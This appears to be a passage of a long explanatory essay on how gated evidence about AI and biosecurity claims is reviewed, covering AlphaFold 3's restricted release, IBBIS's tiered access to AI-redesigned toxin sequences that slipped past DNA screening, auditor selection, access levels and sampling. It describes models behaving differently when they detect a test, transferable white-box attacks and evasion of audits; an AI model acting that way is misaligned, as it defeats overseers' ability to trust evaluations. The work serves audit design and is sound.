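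*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal accepts some papers without open code after considering biosecurity and other factors, and works with their authors on alternatives such as pseudocode. But ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason. One reader commented under Retraction Watch's article that a restricted paper was better than a company keeping its advance secret. That is a reasonable defense of publishing the paper, but it does not explain why Dunbrack could not see the code in confidence.

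More than 500 people had signed the letter by the time the AlphaFold team promised to release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* on November 27, announced that the inference code was available. This code runs the trained model, so outsiders could now test its predictions on their own computers, but they could not use it to repeat the training.

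Since then the code has moved from a non-commercial license to a standard open-source one, but Google DeepMind still decides at its "sole discretion" who receives the weights. Applicants must work for non-commercial organizations, and they may not share the weights outside their organization or use the model's output to train a similar one. These conditions look designed to protect a business and do little to support the biosecurity explanation. Gitter (2025), who also helped write the letter, warns in the talk *Disseminating biological AI models* that mixing commercial interests with biosecurity makes the biosecurity risks harder to judge.

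### The tiered release in *Science*

*Science* has a stricter written policy than the "reasonable request" standard that Skipper described. According to *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025), authors must put all data and code in the paper or in a permanent public repository, with exceptions for reasons such as security and privacy. STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals* describes an analysis of 2,680 *Science* articles from 2021 to 2024. All of them had a data availability statement, but only 69 percent shared data online or in the supplementary materials.

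In October 2025 the journal made a security exception for a paper on DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch customers ordering genes for toxins or dangerous viruses. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins, including the poison ricin, so that the new versions might still work but would look unfamiliar to the software. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the researchers sent their sequences to four developers of screening software, whose systems missed hundreds of potentially dangerous ones. After the developers patched their products, each patched version missed only a few percent.

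The team kept the project confidential until the patches were in wide use, much as security researchers do with software flaws. It also consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts about what to publish. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that some wanted everything public so that the work could be repeated, while others wanted to limit the risk. The team decided to make the paper public and have the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, control access to the sensitive material.

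Researchers who want access must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists with a relevant project. The data and code fall into several tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Successful applicants sign a usage agreement with nondisclosure terms before they receive anything. IBBIS can also declassify material once the risk has fallen.

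AIChE describes IBBIS as a neutral third party. IBBIS is more independent than the paper's authors, but Microsoft gave it an endowment to run the program, and one of the authors, Tessa Alexanian, works there. A scientist who wants to challenge the paper therefore has to apply to an organization with some stake in it. IBBIS could reassure such critics, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing how many applications it receives and refuses, with brief reasons.

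The same gated access now applies to data from a second paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). The team tested whether the patched software could still detect the redesigned genes if a customer ordered them in short pieces. They cut the genes for 5,505 probably dangerous proteins into about 700,000 fragments, and did the same with 1,036 harmless sequences. Two of the four tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (DNA letters), and upgraded versions of the other two did better than the originals. The public can read how the team chose and cut the sequences, but has to ask IBBIS for the fragments and each tool's results.

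The paper's main chart gives each tool a single score, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of dangerous sequences the tool flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of harmless sequences it clears, and FP is the number it flags. A perfect tool scores 1, and the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on pieces of 50 nucleotides.

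The score doesn't distinguish missed threats from false alarms. A tool that missed 550 of the 5,505 dangerous sequences and made no other mistakes would score 0.77. So would a tool that caught every dangerous sequence but wrongly flagged 384 of the 1,036 harmless ones. The first tool would let threats through, while the second would mostly waste the staff's time. Wittmann and colleagues explain in the text that one tool's main problem was missed fragments and another's was false alarms. As with the judge model's errors in the Frontier-7B example, the public part should give the two error rates separately.

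Some questions can also be studied with harmless substitutes. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues used benign proteins to test in the laboratory whether redesigned versions still work. Wittmann and colleagues report that the AI tools may not yet be able to change a protein enough for patched software to miss it while keeping the protein working. Other laboratories can repeat experiments like this without handling a toxin.

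### Who keeps a gate open

Publicly released code needs little or no maintenance, but someone has to answer requests for gated files. Gitter considers the gates on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, "quite good", but finds that restricted records on Zenodo, a general research archive, lack features he would like. On both sites, the person or group that owns the files normally decides who gets them. If the owner is a doctoral student who later leaves research, the files may stay online for years while requests go unanswered.

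A laboratory can reduce this risk on Hugging Face by using an organization's account instead of one person's. An institution can also manage access. ImmPort, an American repository of immunology data, sends requests for sensitive studies to a separate repository run by the National Institutes of Health. Applicants have to prove their identity, get approval for the planned research and sign an agreement.

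| Gate | Who decides | What happens when the authors leave |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face gated repository | The owner of the repository | A shared organization account can continue; a personal one may go unattended |
| Zenodo restricted record | The owner of the record | The record remains, but someone must still answer requests |
| AlphaFold 3 weights | Google DeepMind | The company continues to decide |
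| ImmPort controlled studies | A National Institutes of Health repository | The repository continues to handle requests |
| IBBIS | A committee of biosecurity experts | The endowment pays for the program, and another trusted organization can take over |

IBBIS has the best arrangements for the long term, but few research groups can afford an endowment. A cheaper precaution is to name at least two people who can approve requests and to agree, before publication, who will replace them. Gitter also quotes the stricter view that researchers should foresee when a model would be too dangerous to share even through a gate, and not build it. The three-tier scheme is more permissive because it lets authors mention evidence that no outsider can examine, but only as context.

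A small project can release its material in tiers without the work of running a gate. The project behind *Do not hide the work. Do not break the review boundary* (2026) divides its material into what it opens now, what it opens later and what it keeps private. By its own account, it releases small programs that anyone can run, such as a scoring script with sample output. It leaves the anonymous version of its code unchanged while a paper is under double-blind review. After the decision, it publishes a new version with a history of changes, even if the conference rejects the paper. It keeps customer data and the software that runs its product private.

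The project requires that outsiders be able to reproduce its public claims from public material, except for claims it labels as concerning only its product or future work. That exception is large, because customers presumably care most about the product. For all other claims, a companion page, *Public records, evidence boundaries, and challenge routes*, invites critics to submit counterexamples that identify the exact public claim they dispute and include the smallest input that shows the problem.

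## Choosing and admitting reviewers

A scientist who wants the restricted files on redesigned toxins applies to IBBIS, and a committee decides. Most gated evidence about AI models has no application process. Instead, the developer invites a reviewer, they agree on terms, and readers learn who the reviewer was only if and when the review is published. Whoever chooses the reviewer has to check that they are competent, independent and able to keep the material safe. The chooser also has to settle the confidentiality agreement, payment, length of service and grounds for removal.

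### From the first check to removal

The competence a reviewer needs depends on the claim. In the Frontier-7B example, a biologist could judge whether the weapons prompts were realistic but might not notice how the judge model's errors affected the score. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because otherwise nobody can audit the missing roles. That standard is demanding for an audit of a whole company, but two or three people may be enough for a single claim.

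*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of organization that could carry out a compliance review. Such a review checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework but does not assess the framework's quality.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
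|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation organizations | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) lack only knowledge of frontier AI, and evaluation organizations such as METR and Apollo Research are the only group rated highly for it. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest pairing the two, though they warn that sharing responsibility can make it unclear who is accountable for the result. Brundage and colleagues propose that one lead auditor take responsibility for everything, including subcontractors' work.

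The ratings are the authors' own judgments, and METR is one of the institutions they work for. The five criteria do not include independence, although the paper discusses it elsewhere. A developer that relied on the table alone could choose a highly rated firm that earns most of its income from that developer.

Homewood and colleagues suggest vetting reviewers for security much as a company vets new employees. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about a dozen a year. This risk hardly justifies refusing all outside review. A developer should write down its security requirements before considering candidates. Otherwise it can reject an inconvenient candidate on security grounds, and nobody can tell whether it held a friendlier one to a lower standard.

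The confidentiality agreement should state what the reviewer may examine, how they may store and use it, what happens after a breach, and how long the reviewer will serve. A reviewer who stays for years learns where a company's weak points are, but also forms friendships there that can make them less independent.

Removing reviewers is the least developed step. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a reviewer's accreditation, modeled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. Without such a body, a developer can get rid of a critical reviewer just by not inviting them to examine the next model. This would be harder to do quietly if an agreement fixed the reviewer's term in advance and required both sides to announce an early end and the reason for it.

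### The developer picks

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly chosen their own reviewers. OpenAI even approves the individual staff whom outside organizations embed in the company, and Anthropic chose the firm Faculty as an embedded evaluator. This is quick, and a developer knows which outsiders have handled sensitive material before. But an evaluator that wants access to the next model has to stay on good terms with the company, which Brundage and colleagues think may lead evaluators to soften their criticism.

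Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors also face financial pressure to keep large clients, and that small firms may feel it more strongly because each client provides a larger share of their income. But a firm also has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to resist this pressure.

Brundage and colleagues propose these safeguards, most of which come from financial auditing:

- The lead auditor holds no direct shares in the developer, and everyone else on the team discloses theirs.
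- No single client provides a large share of the auditor's income. Other industries often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent.
- Payment does not depend on the result, and the auditor keeps consulting and other services strictly separate.
- People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period.
- A public register lists financial and advisory ties.
- Contracts follow standard terms, so that a developer cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

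The income limit would be hard to meet. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. To keep a $600,000 client below 10 percent of its fees, an auditor must earn more than $6 million a year. For a $1 million client, it must earn more than $10 million. An auditor that works only for frontier developers, all paying the same, needs at least 11 of them. In May 2025, only 12 companies had published a safety framework. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit, although an auditor could also find clients elsewhere in the industry.

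A nonprofit that runs on donations and refuses fees easily meets the limit. It still depends on the developer for access, so refusing fees removes only part of the pressure.

Homewood and colleagues also advise developers to avoid reviewers who sell them anything else, including model evaluations. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion to bring in an evaluation organization, which may know the model because the developer paid it to run tests. If the safety report relies on those tests, the organization would partly be reviewing its own work. The developer could hire one organization to test the model and another to review the report, though it may have trouble finding two.

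Someone other than the developer could also pay. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a regulator-run fund, large business customers and an industry levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but there is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works. The paper recommends none of them yet, though it calls for progress by the end of 2026. Under the White House commitments, each of the six companies is instead hiring its own auditor by December 31.

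### A third body picks

Under the three-tier scheme that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for NeurIPS, authors would not choose who reads their confidential evidence. The proposal's appendices describe a standing panel of five to seven members, who would serve fixed three-year terms. For each paper, the conference's senior program committee would pick a host, an institution with secure systems and knowledge of the subject. A paper on biological weapons might go to a government AI institute, and one on autonomous hacking to METR. Authors would have seven days to ask for a different host, for example because of a conflict of interest, but the committee would decide.

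A panel member must step aside in any of four cases:

- they have written a paper with one of the authors in the past five years;
- they have had a funding relationship with the submitting organization in the past 24 months;
- they own more of its shares than an ordinary index fund would give them;
- a member of their immediate family works there.

The host knows who the authors are because it must confirm their identity and keep track of the files. It gives the panel the evidence, the claim inventory and the scope statement with names removed.

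The recusal rules and author anonymity interfere with each other. Members who do not know who wrote a paper cannot tell whether they should step aside. They declare their ties in writing at the start of each cycle and again when they receive a paper, so the host could compare the declarations with the list of authors, but the protocol does not assign this job to anyone. If a member with known ties to one company were absent, the others would also have a strong hint about where the paper came from. With seven members, the host could avoid this by assigning five to each paper and never explaining why it left out the other two. The published statement, which names the members who stepped aside, could wait until the review is over.

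The appendices also differ on who does the reviewing. In the panel appendix, panel members examine the evidence and write the public statement. In the host appendix, the host's reviewers write the statement under their own procedures, and the NeurIPS panel checks only that the statement is consistent with the scheme. Those reviewers work for the institution that knows the authors' names, and it is unclear whether the recusal rules apply to them.

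The membership rules are also inconsistent. The main text limits the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, but the appendix also admits researchers from evaluation organizations such as METR, provided that no single developer supplies most of the organization's funding. Admitting these researchers makes sense because they have done more of this work than almost anyone, but the funding rule is weak. An evaluator whose employer gets 49 percent of its money from one developer could join the panel, while an academic who had received a small grant from any frontier laboratory in the past two years could not. The evaluator would have to step aside when that developer submitted a paper, but could still judge papers by the developer's competitors.

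The workload looks manageable. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 200 to 300 panel-hours for a trial with five papers, or 40 to 60 hours a paper. On a panel of five to seven members, each member would work about 29 to 60 hours in total, or 6 to 12 hours per paper, including the panel's meetings.

This may not be enough time to review the evidence. The Frontier-7B claim rests on 2,400 private prompts. If the panel members divided the prompts among themselves and did nothing but read, they would have 60 to 90 seconds for each prompt and no time for the scoring rules or the threshold. The panel would have to read a sample, and its public statement should give the sample's size and how the panel drew it.

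Two smaller gaps would need fixing before a trial. The confidentiality agreements have termination clauses tied to the paper's publication or rejection. Access should end then, but the duty of secrecy should continue because the prompts remain just as dangerous. The list of penalties also covers only authors, so a member who hid a conflict of interest would face only the penalties, if any, in the confidentiality agreement.

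### The law sets the criteria

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, already sets out a legal system for admitting researchers. According to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, researchers previously relied on the platforms' voluntary schemes, which limited what they could study. Researchers seeking evidence about AI models today are in much the same position.

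Researchers can now apply for unpublished data held by services that reach at least 10 percent of the EU's population each month. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. An applicant must:

1. belong to a research organization;
2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose who funds the research;
4. be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
5. need the data, for the period requested, to do the research;
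6. study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them;
7. promise to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

The applicant need not live in the EU, as *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains. Each member state has an independent authority, the Digital Services Coordinator, that can first assess the application. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the final decision and sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland.

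A company therefore cannot simply choose a friendly researcher. The conditions are strict on independence and would rule out the commercial firms in the table from Homewood and colleagues. No condition tests competence directly, so membership of a research organization has to serve as a proxy. That may be good enough for advertising data, but anyone who wants to read weapons prompts should also have to show relevant expertise.

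The system has been slow so far. In July 2025, the Commission published the detailed rules, which cover data formats and what coordinators and platforms must make public to help applicants (European Commission, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The coordinators began assessing applications on October 29, according to Medienrat (2025), a Belgian media regulator. Ireland issued guidance for applicants on February 20, 2026 (MLex, *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access*, 2026). By May 19, the coordinators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

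By mid-September, more than ten months after assessments began, the coordinators who assess researchers' applications for platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act had approved none. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports this from a lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Coordinators put several rounds of questions to applicants before they consider approval. Applicants need a data management plan and an assessment of the risks to personal data and security that meets international standards, and they must apply separately for each platform. The platforms had fought the rules, arguing that the data were too sensitive for researchers to handle, though Weller noted that they regularly sell such data.

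The system now covers an AI product, ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A researcher could plausibly ask OpenAI for data on how ChatGPT answers questions about elections, or on what it shows to minors. It is unclear whether a coordinator would treat the transcripts of a weapons test as evidence about a search engine.

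| | Developer picks | Conference panel | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company | Program committee picks the host; a standing panel reviews | National coordinators |
| Competence | The company's judgment | Academic post, or work at a government institute or evaluation organization | Membership of a research organization |
| Independence | Whatever the contract requires | Recusal for co-authorship, funding, shares and family | No commercial interests; disclosed funding |
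| Who pays the reviewer | The company or donors | The host or the NeurIPS Foundation | The researcher's own funders |
| Record | In regular use | Proposal only | No approvals by mid-September 2026 |

### Experts with ties

Strict independence rules are hard to apply because there are few qualified reviewers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred full-time staff on frontier AI safety testing. METR has between 21 and 50, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute more than 100 in technical roles. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. The proposals for reform come from the same small group of people. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that might get more work if audits became common.

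Suppose an engineer designed a developer's hacking tests, left 14 months ago, and still owns shares that she cannot easily sell because the company is private. She probably knows the weaknesses of those tests better than anyone outside the company. Under Brundage and colleagues' safeguards, she could not lead an audit of her former employer, but she could do a narrow technical task if the team disclosed her shares. Under the NeurIPS rules, she could not review the company's papers. She would probably fail the Digital Services Act's independence condition.

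The first of these answers seems best for now, if her role is tightly limited. The audit team should ask her where the tests are weak and let her check technical details, but someone without ties should decide what the evidence supports. She has a financial interest in a good result and may be reluctant to criticize tests she designed. Brundage and colleagues recognize that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which improved results when it was required in financial auditing.

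The shortage is also a reason to train people who have no ties to developers. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with specialties such as biosecurity or cybersecurity, and find training academic researchers this way particularly promising. A university statistician could learn how a developer scores its tests fairly quickly, whereas a former employee may need years to sell their shares and grow distant from friends at the company. Until more such people are trained, a rule excluding everyone with a connection would mostly admit reviewers who miss problems.

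### Signs of poor admission

Readers seldom see how a developer chose its reviewer, but they can look for signs of a bad choice, such as using the same reviewer every time. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, as well as part of its February 2026 Risk Report. The field is small, so this is weak evidence of favoritism, and METR publicly called one of Anthropic's sentences inaccurate. It would be more worrying if a reviewer returned year after year without ever reporting a disagreement, or if a developer replaced a critical reviewer without explanation.

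Undisclosed payment is another bad sign. According to Brundage and colleagues, some evaluators work under contracts so confidential that even their names are kept secret. An assurance that the fee did not depend on the result helps but is not enough, because the reviewer may hope for another contract. The review should state who paid for it (or that nobody did), roughly what share of the reviewer's income came from the developer, and whether the reviewer sells the developer any other service.

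Refusals without reasons are the hardest to detect. The European coordinators have moved slowly, but the public at least knows how many people applied and how many were admitted. A developer has no duty to count the reviewers it turned away. Without naming anybody, it could publish how many candidates it considered and how many it refused over competence, conflicts of interest or security. It should also give each refused candidate the specific reason, so that someone who failed only on security can fix the problem and apply again.

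## How reviewers see gated evidence, and what each kind of access can show

After a developer admits a reviewer, the two must still agree on what the reviewer will see and how, which limits the claims the reviewer can test. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made this point in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, when almost every known outside audit of a leading model consisted of sending it prompts and reading the answers. They concluded that readers cannot interpret an audit unless it states what access the auditors had. Reviewers have since had deeper access, as in METR's review of GPT-5.6, but METR did not list the weights among the materials it received.

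### From queries to meeting notes

Casper and colleagues use "black-box access" for the shallowest kind, in which a reviewer can only query the model. One bad answer is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability or that a safeguard fails. But queries can't show that a failure never happens, because the possible prompts are practically endless and testing some of them guarantees nothing about the rest without further assumptions. A reviewer who queries a finished product also can't study its filters separately from the model, so it may be unclear whether the model or a filter blocked a request.

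*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for any audit because queries give concrete evidence about the system itself, expose less of the developer's property than deeper access does, and show how the system would behave in practice. Query results reflect behavior in practice only if the reviewer tests the same version and settings that customers get, and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

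*Raw reasoning and probabilities* are forms of grey-box access, which lets reviewers see part of a model's inner workings. Raw reasoning may contain the only sign that a model suspects it is being tested. Finding no such sign is weaker evidence than finding one, because language models' explanations for their answers often don't match how they reached them.

A language model also calculates a probability for every possible next word before it picks one. Suppose a test requires a one-word verdict, and the model would give the dangerous verdict once in a thousand attempts. A reviewer who sees only the answers might need thousands of attempts to notice, but one who sees the probabilities can read 0.001 from a single run. The probabilities are less useful for long answers, because a dangerous answer could be worded in too many ways to add up the probabilities of them all. Developers have a reason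 to hide the probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's design, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

White-box access lets reviewers see the model's weights and its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a prompt. Reviewers can then use software to calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model toward a forbidden answer. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, used prompts found this way on an open model. Reviewers can also retrain the model to expose abilities that its refusals had hidden, which may take only a small number of harmful examples.

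Casper and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who wants to know whether a model panders to users according to their politics. A reviewer who can only query the model has to collect conversations and look for pandering. If the reviewer can also see the activations, they can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent the information it would need to pander. This is better evidence than a set of conversations that show no pandering, although the program may have been too weak to find the information. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

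To learn how the model came to be the way it is, reviewers need *training records*, such as data, code, settings and logs, because the weights do not show this. Bucknall and colleagues mention GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Programmers had posted many TikZ animals online, so without the training data nobody could tell whether the model was reasoning or adapting something it had seen. Dataset audits have also found child-abuse material that the makers of widely used collections had overlooked. Records of computing use can help to reveal undisclosed training runs. But a reviewer who has read every training document still has to test the model to find out what it learned.

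*Organizational records* include board minutes, meeting notes, approval emails, decision logs and incident reports, and reviewers usually combine them with staff interviews. They can test claims about conduct that access to the model cannot settle, such as a claim that the company postpones a release when a safety test fails. Gomez and colleagues cite audits related to Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. They also describe the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 breach but had not patched known flaws. Because a company can keep good records and still have an unsafe system, reviewers also need technical evidence.

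Each kind of access has a security cost, and reviewers lose something specific if the developer refuses it.

| Access | What the developer risks | What reviewers cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Little beyond ordinary use, unless the version has relaxed refusals | How this particular model behaves |
| Raw reasoning and probabilities | Rivals copying the model's abilities or learning about its design | Whether the model suspected a test; exact rates of rare short answers |
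| Weights and activations | Theft of the whole model | How the model behaves under the strongest attacks or after retraining |
| Training records | Loss of trade secrets, exposure of personal data, copyright claims | Whether a high score came from memory; whether there were undisclosed training runs |
| Organizational records | Exposure of weak controls and internal disputes | Whether the company followed its own rules |

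Security risk does not rise steadily down the table. Organization charts and governance policies are much less dangerous to share than weights, and Gomez and colleagues consider them the clearest case for unrestricted access. The value of a developer's weights is a poor reason to withhold its release decisions. When a developer can't safely provide technical evidence, Gomez and colleagues would have auditors offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the gap affects their conclusion.

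### How many transcripts are enough

Reviewers who study real use often read a sample of transcripts. Suppose a developer claims that its model almost never deletes a user's files without permission, and a reviewer finds no such case in 300 randomly chosen transcripts. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no case in n transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent for a rate of 1 percent and 300 transcripts. The reviewer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 percent. A model that handles a million conversations a day could still delete files without permission in nearly 10,000 of them.

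If the model does this once in every thousand conversations, a sample of 300 has only a 26 percent chance of including a case. For a 95 percent chance, the reviewer needs about 3,000 transcripts (solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 for n). At five minutes each, reading them takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. If the reader overlooks a fifth of the cases, the number needed rises to about 3,750. A language model could do the first reading, but then the reviewer needs to know how many cases it misses, as with the judge model in the Frontier-7B example.

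These figures are valid only if every transcript had the same chance of selection. Suppose a developer holds 100,000 transcripts, of which 5,000 contain the fault. A random sample of 300 has about a one in five million chance of including none of them. If the developer instead picks all 300 from the other 95,000, the reviewer will find nothing, however high the fault rate is. This could happen without any dishonesty. For example, the developer's export tool could skip sessions that crashed, which may be the ones where something went wrong.

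The reviewer should therefore choose the transcripts. The developer can number them all and publish a fingerprint of the full list, and the reviewer can then pick numbers at random. Brundage and colleagues also recommend random sampling of logs as a safeguard against selective disclosure. This method misses sessions that the developer never logged, so the reviewer should compare the length of the list with an independent count, such as billing records. Transcripts from a few users are also weaker evidence than the same number from many users, because one user's conversations tend to resemble each other.

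Even a perfect random sample describes only ordinary use. Attackers choose their prompts carefully, and an attack that appears in one conversation in a million may work every time somebody tries it. To show that a safeguard resists attack, reviewers need to attack it deliberately, preferably with white-box access.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine the kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level indicates how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

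| Level | Typical access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, raw reasoning, probabilities, some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need expert prompting; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
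| AAL-2, months | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, incident information, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, several years | All models, training data, computing records and internal safety communications | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Collusion among several parties; tampered monitoring or hardware |
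| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

METR's work on GPT-5.6 was roughly at AAL-1, although the incident information it received belongs to AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, at a cost of several million dollars a year per company.

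The largest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest. An AAL-2 report gives little assurance to a reader who doubts either assumption.

The levels also depend on how much of the company the auditors examined. An audit can be right about a public chatbot but miss an internal version with broader permissions, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Auditors with deep access to one model can still make this mistake if they don't know which other models exist.

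### Interfaces, reading rooms, laptops and clean rooms

Reviewers usually get access through a *programming interface*, which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues propose extending these interfaces to allow "de facto white-box" access, in which reviewers can run white-box analyses but can't copy the weights. Deciding which requests are safe is difficult. A small portion of the weights is unlikely to help a thief, but certain products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

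In a *supervised reading room*, reviewers go to the developer's office to read documents that they may not copy or take away. Gomez and colleagues would require physical presence for the most sensitive material, such as details of newly found vulnerabilities. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, since its more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. A reading room works well for reading board minutes but poorly for analyzing 3,000 transcripts.

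A reviewer with a *company device*, usually a laptop that the developer secures and monitors, can search files and work for weeks, and the company can cut off access at any time. Evaluators who work inside a developer, as some now do at OpenAI, may need this long-term access. But a reviewer should not keep private test questions or draft conclusions on a machine that the company under review can inspect.

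A *clean room* is an isolated physical or digital space for examining sensitive material. Companies use them before mergers, when a buyer needs to study a competitor's secrets. In the version Gomez and colleagues describe, the reviewer works on a remote desktop that has no connection to other networks and gives access only to approved models. The developer disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and logs everything the reviewer does. The developer can also limit the reviewer's time and number of queries, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research examine the raw reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

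All four methods mainly protect the developer. The more closely a company watches a reviewer, the more it learns about the reviewer's test.

### The mutual privacy problem

Evaluators need to keep their questions from the developer as well as the public, because the developer might train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars contained software that recognized an official emissions test and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it normally knows when one is happening and controls the system throughout.

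They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅). Let P_E be the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M the information that the owner needs. The problem is *mutual* if these sets also overlap (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅). For example, the evaluator needs to run the model, but the owner keeps its weights private. The owner needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the simplest way to get it is to watch the test, which the evaluator keeps private.

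Running the test through the developer's interface keeps the model private but can expose the test questions to the developer. Some developers promise certain customers that they will not retain data, but an evaluator has no obvious way to verify this. ARC-AGI's creators therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of reasoning questions and withheld their fully private set.

Keeping evaluation methods secret from developers can also make evaluators less effective. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior if it had known more about their method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more information about the model, even if evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what the company already knows. This is probably right for a fixed set of questions,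 which a leak would ruin. It is less convincing for open-ended investigation, where the developer's engineers may know which tools the model handles badly.

One solution could be a trusted intermediary that sees both the model and the test, if the two parties can agree on one. Another is cryptography. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) discusses homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted, and multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs to each other. Brundage and colleagues favor zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but say they need to become more efficient for use at scale. For now, the method tested most in practice relies on special hardware.

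### Remote execution and enclaves

PySyft is free software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets researchers study data they never see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes its use in a 2023 project with the French video site Dailymotion. The company put its records on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data in the same format. The researchers used the mock data to write their analysis code, then submitted the code with an explanation of their question. Dailymotion reviewed and approved the code and ran it on the real records, and the researchers received only the results. The researchers found that the site's algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos.

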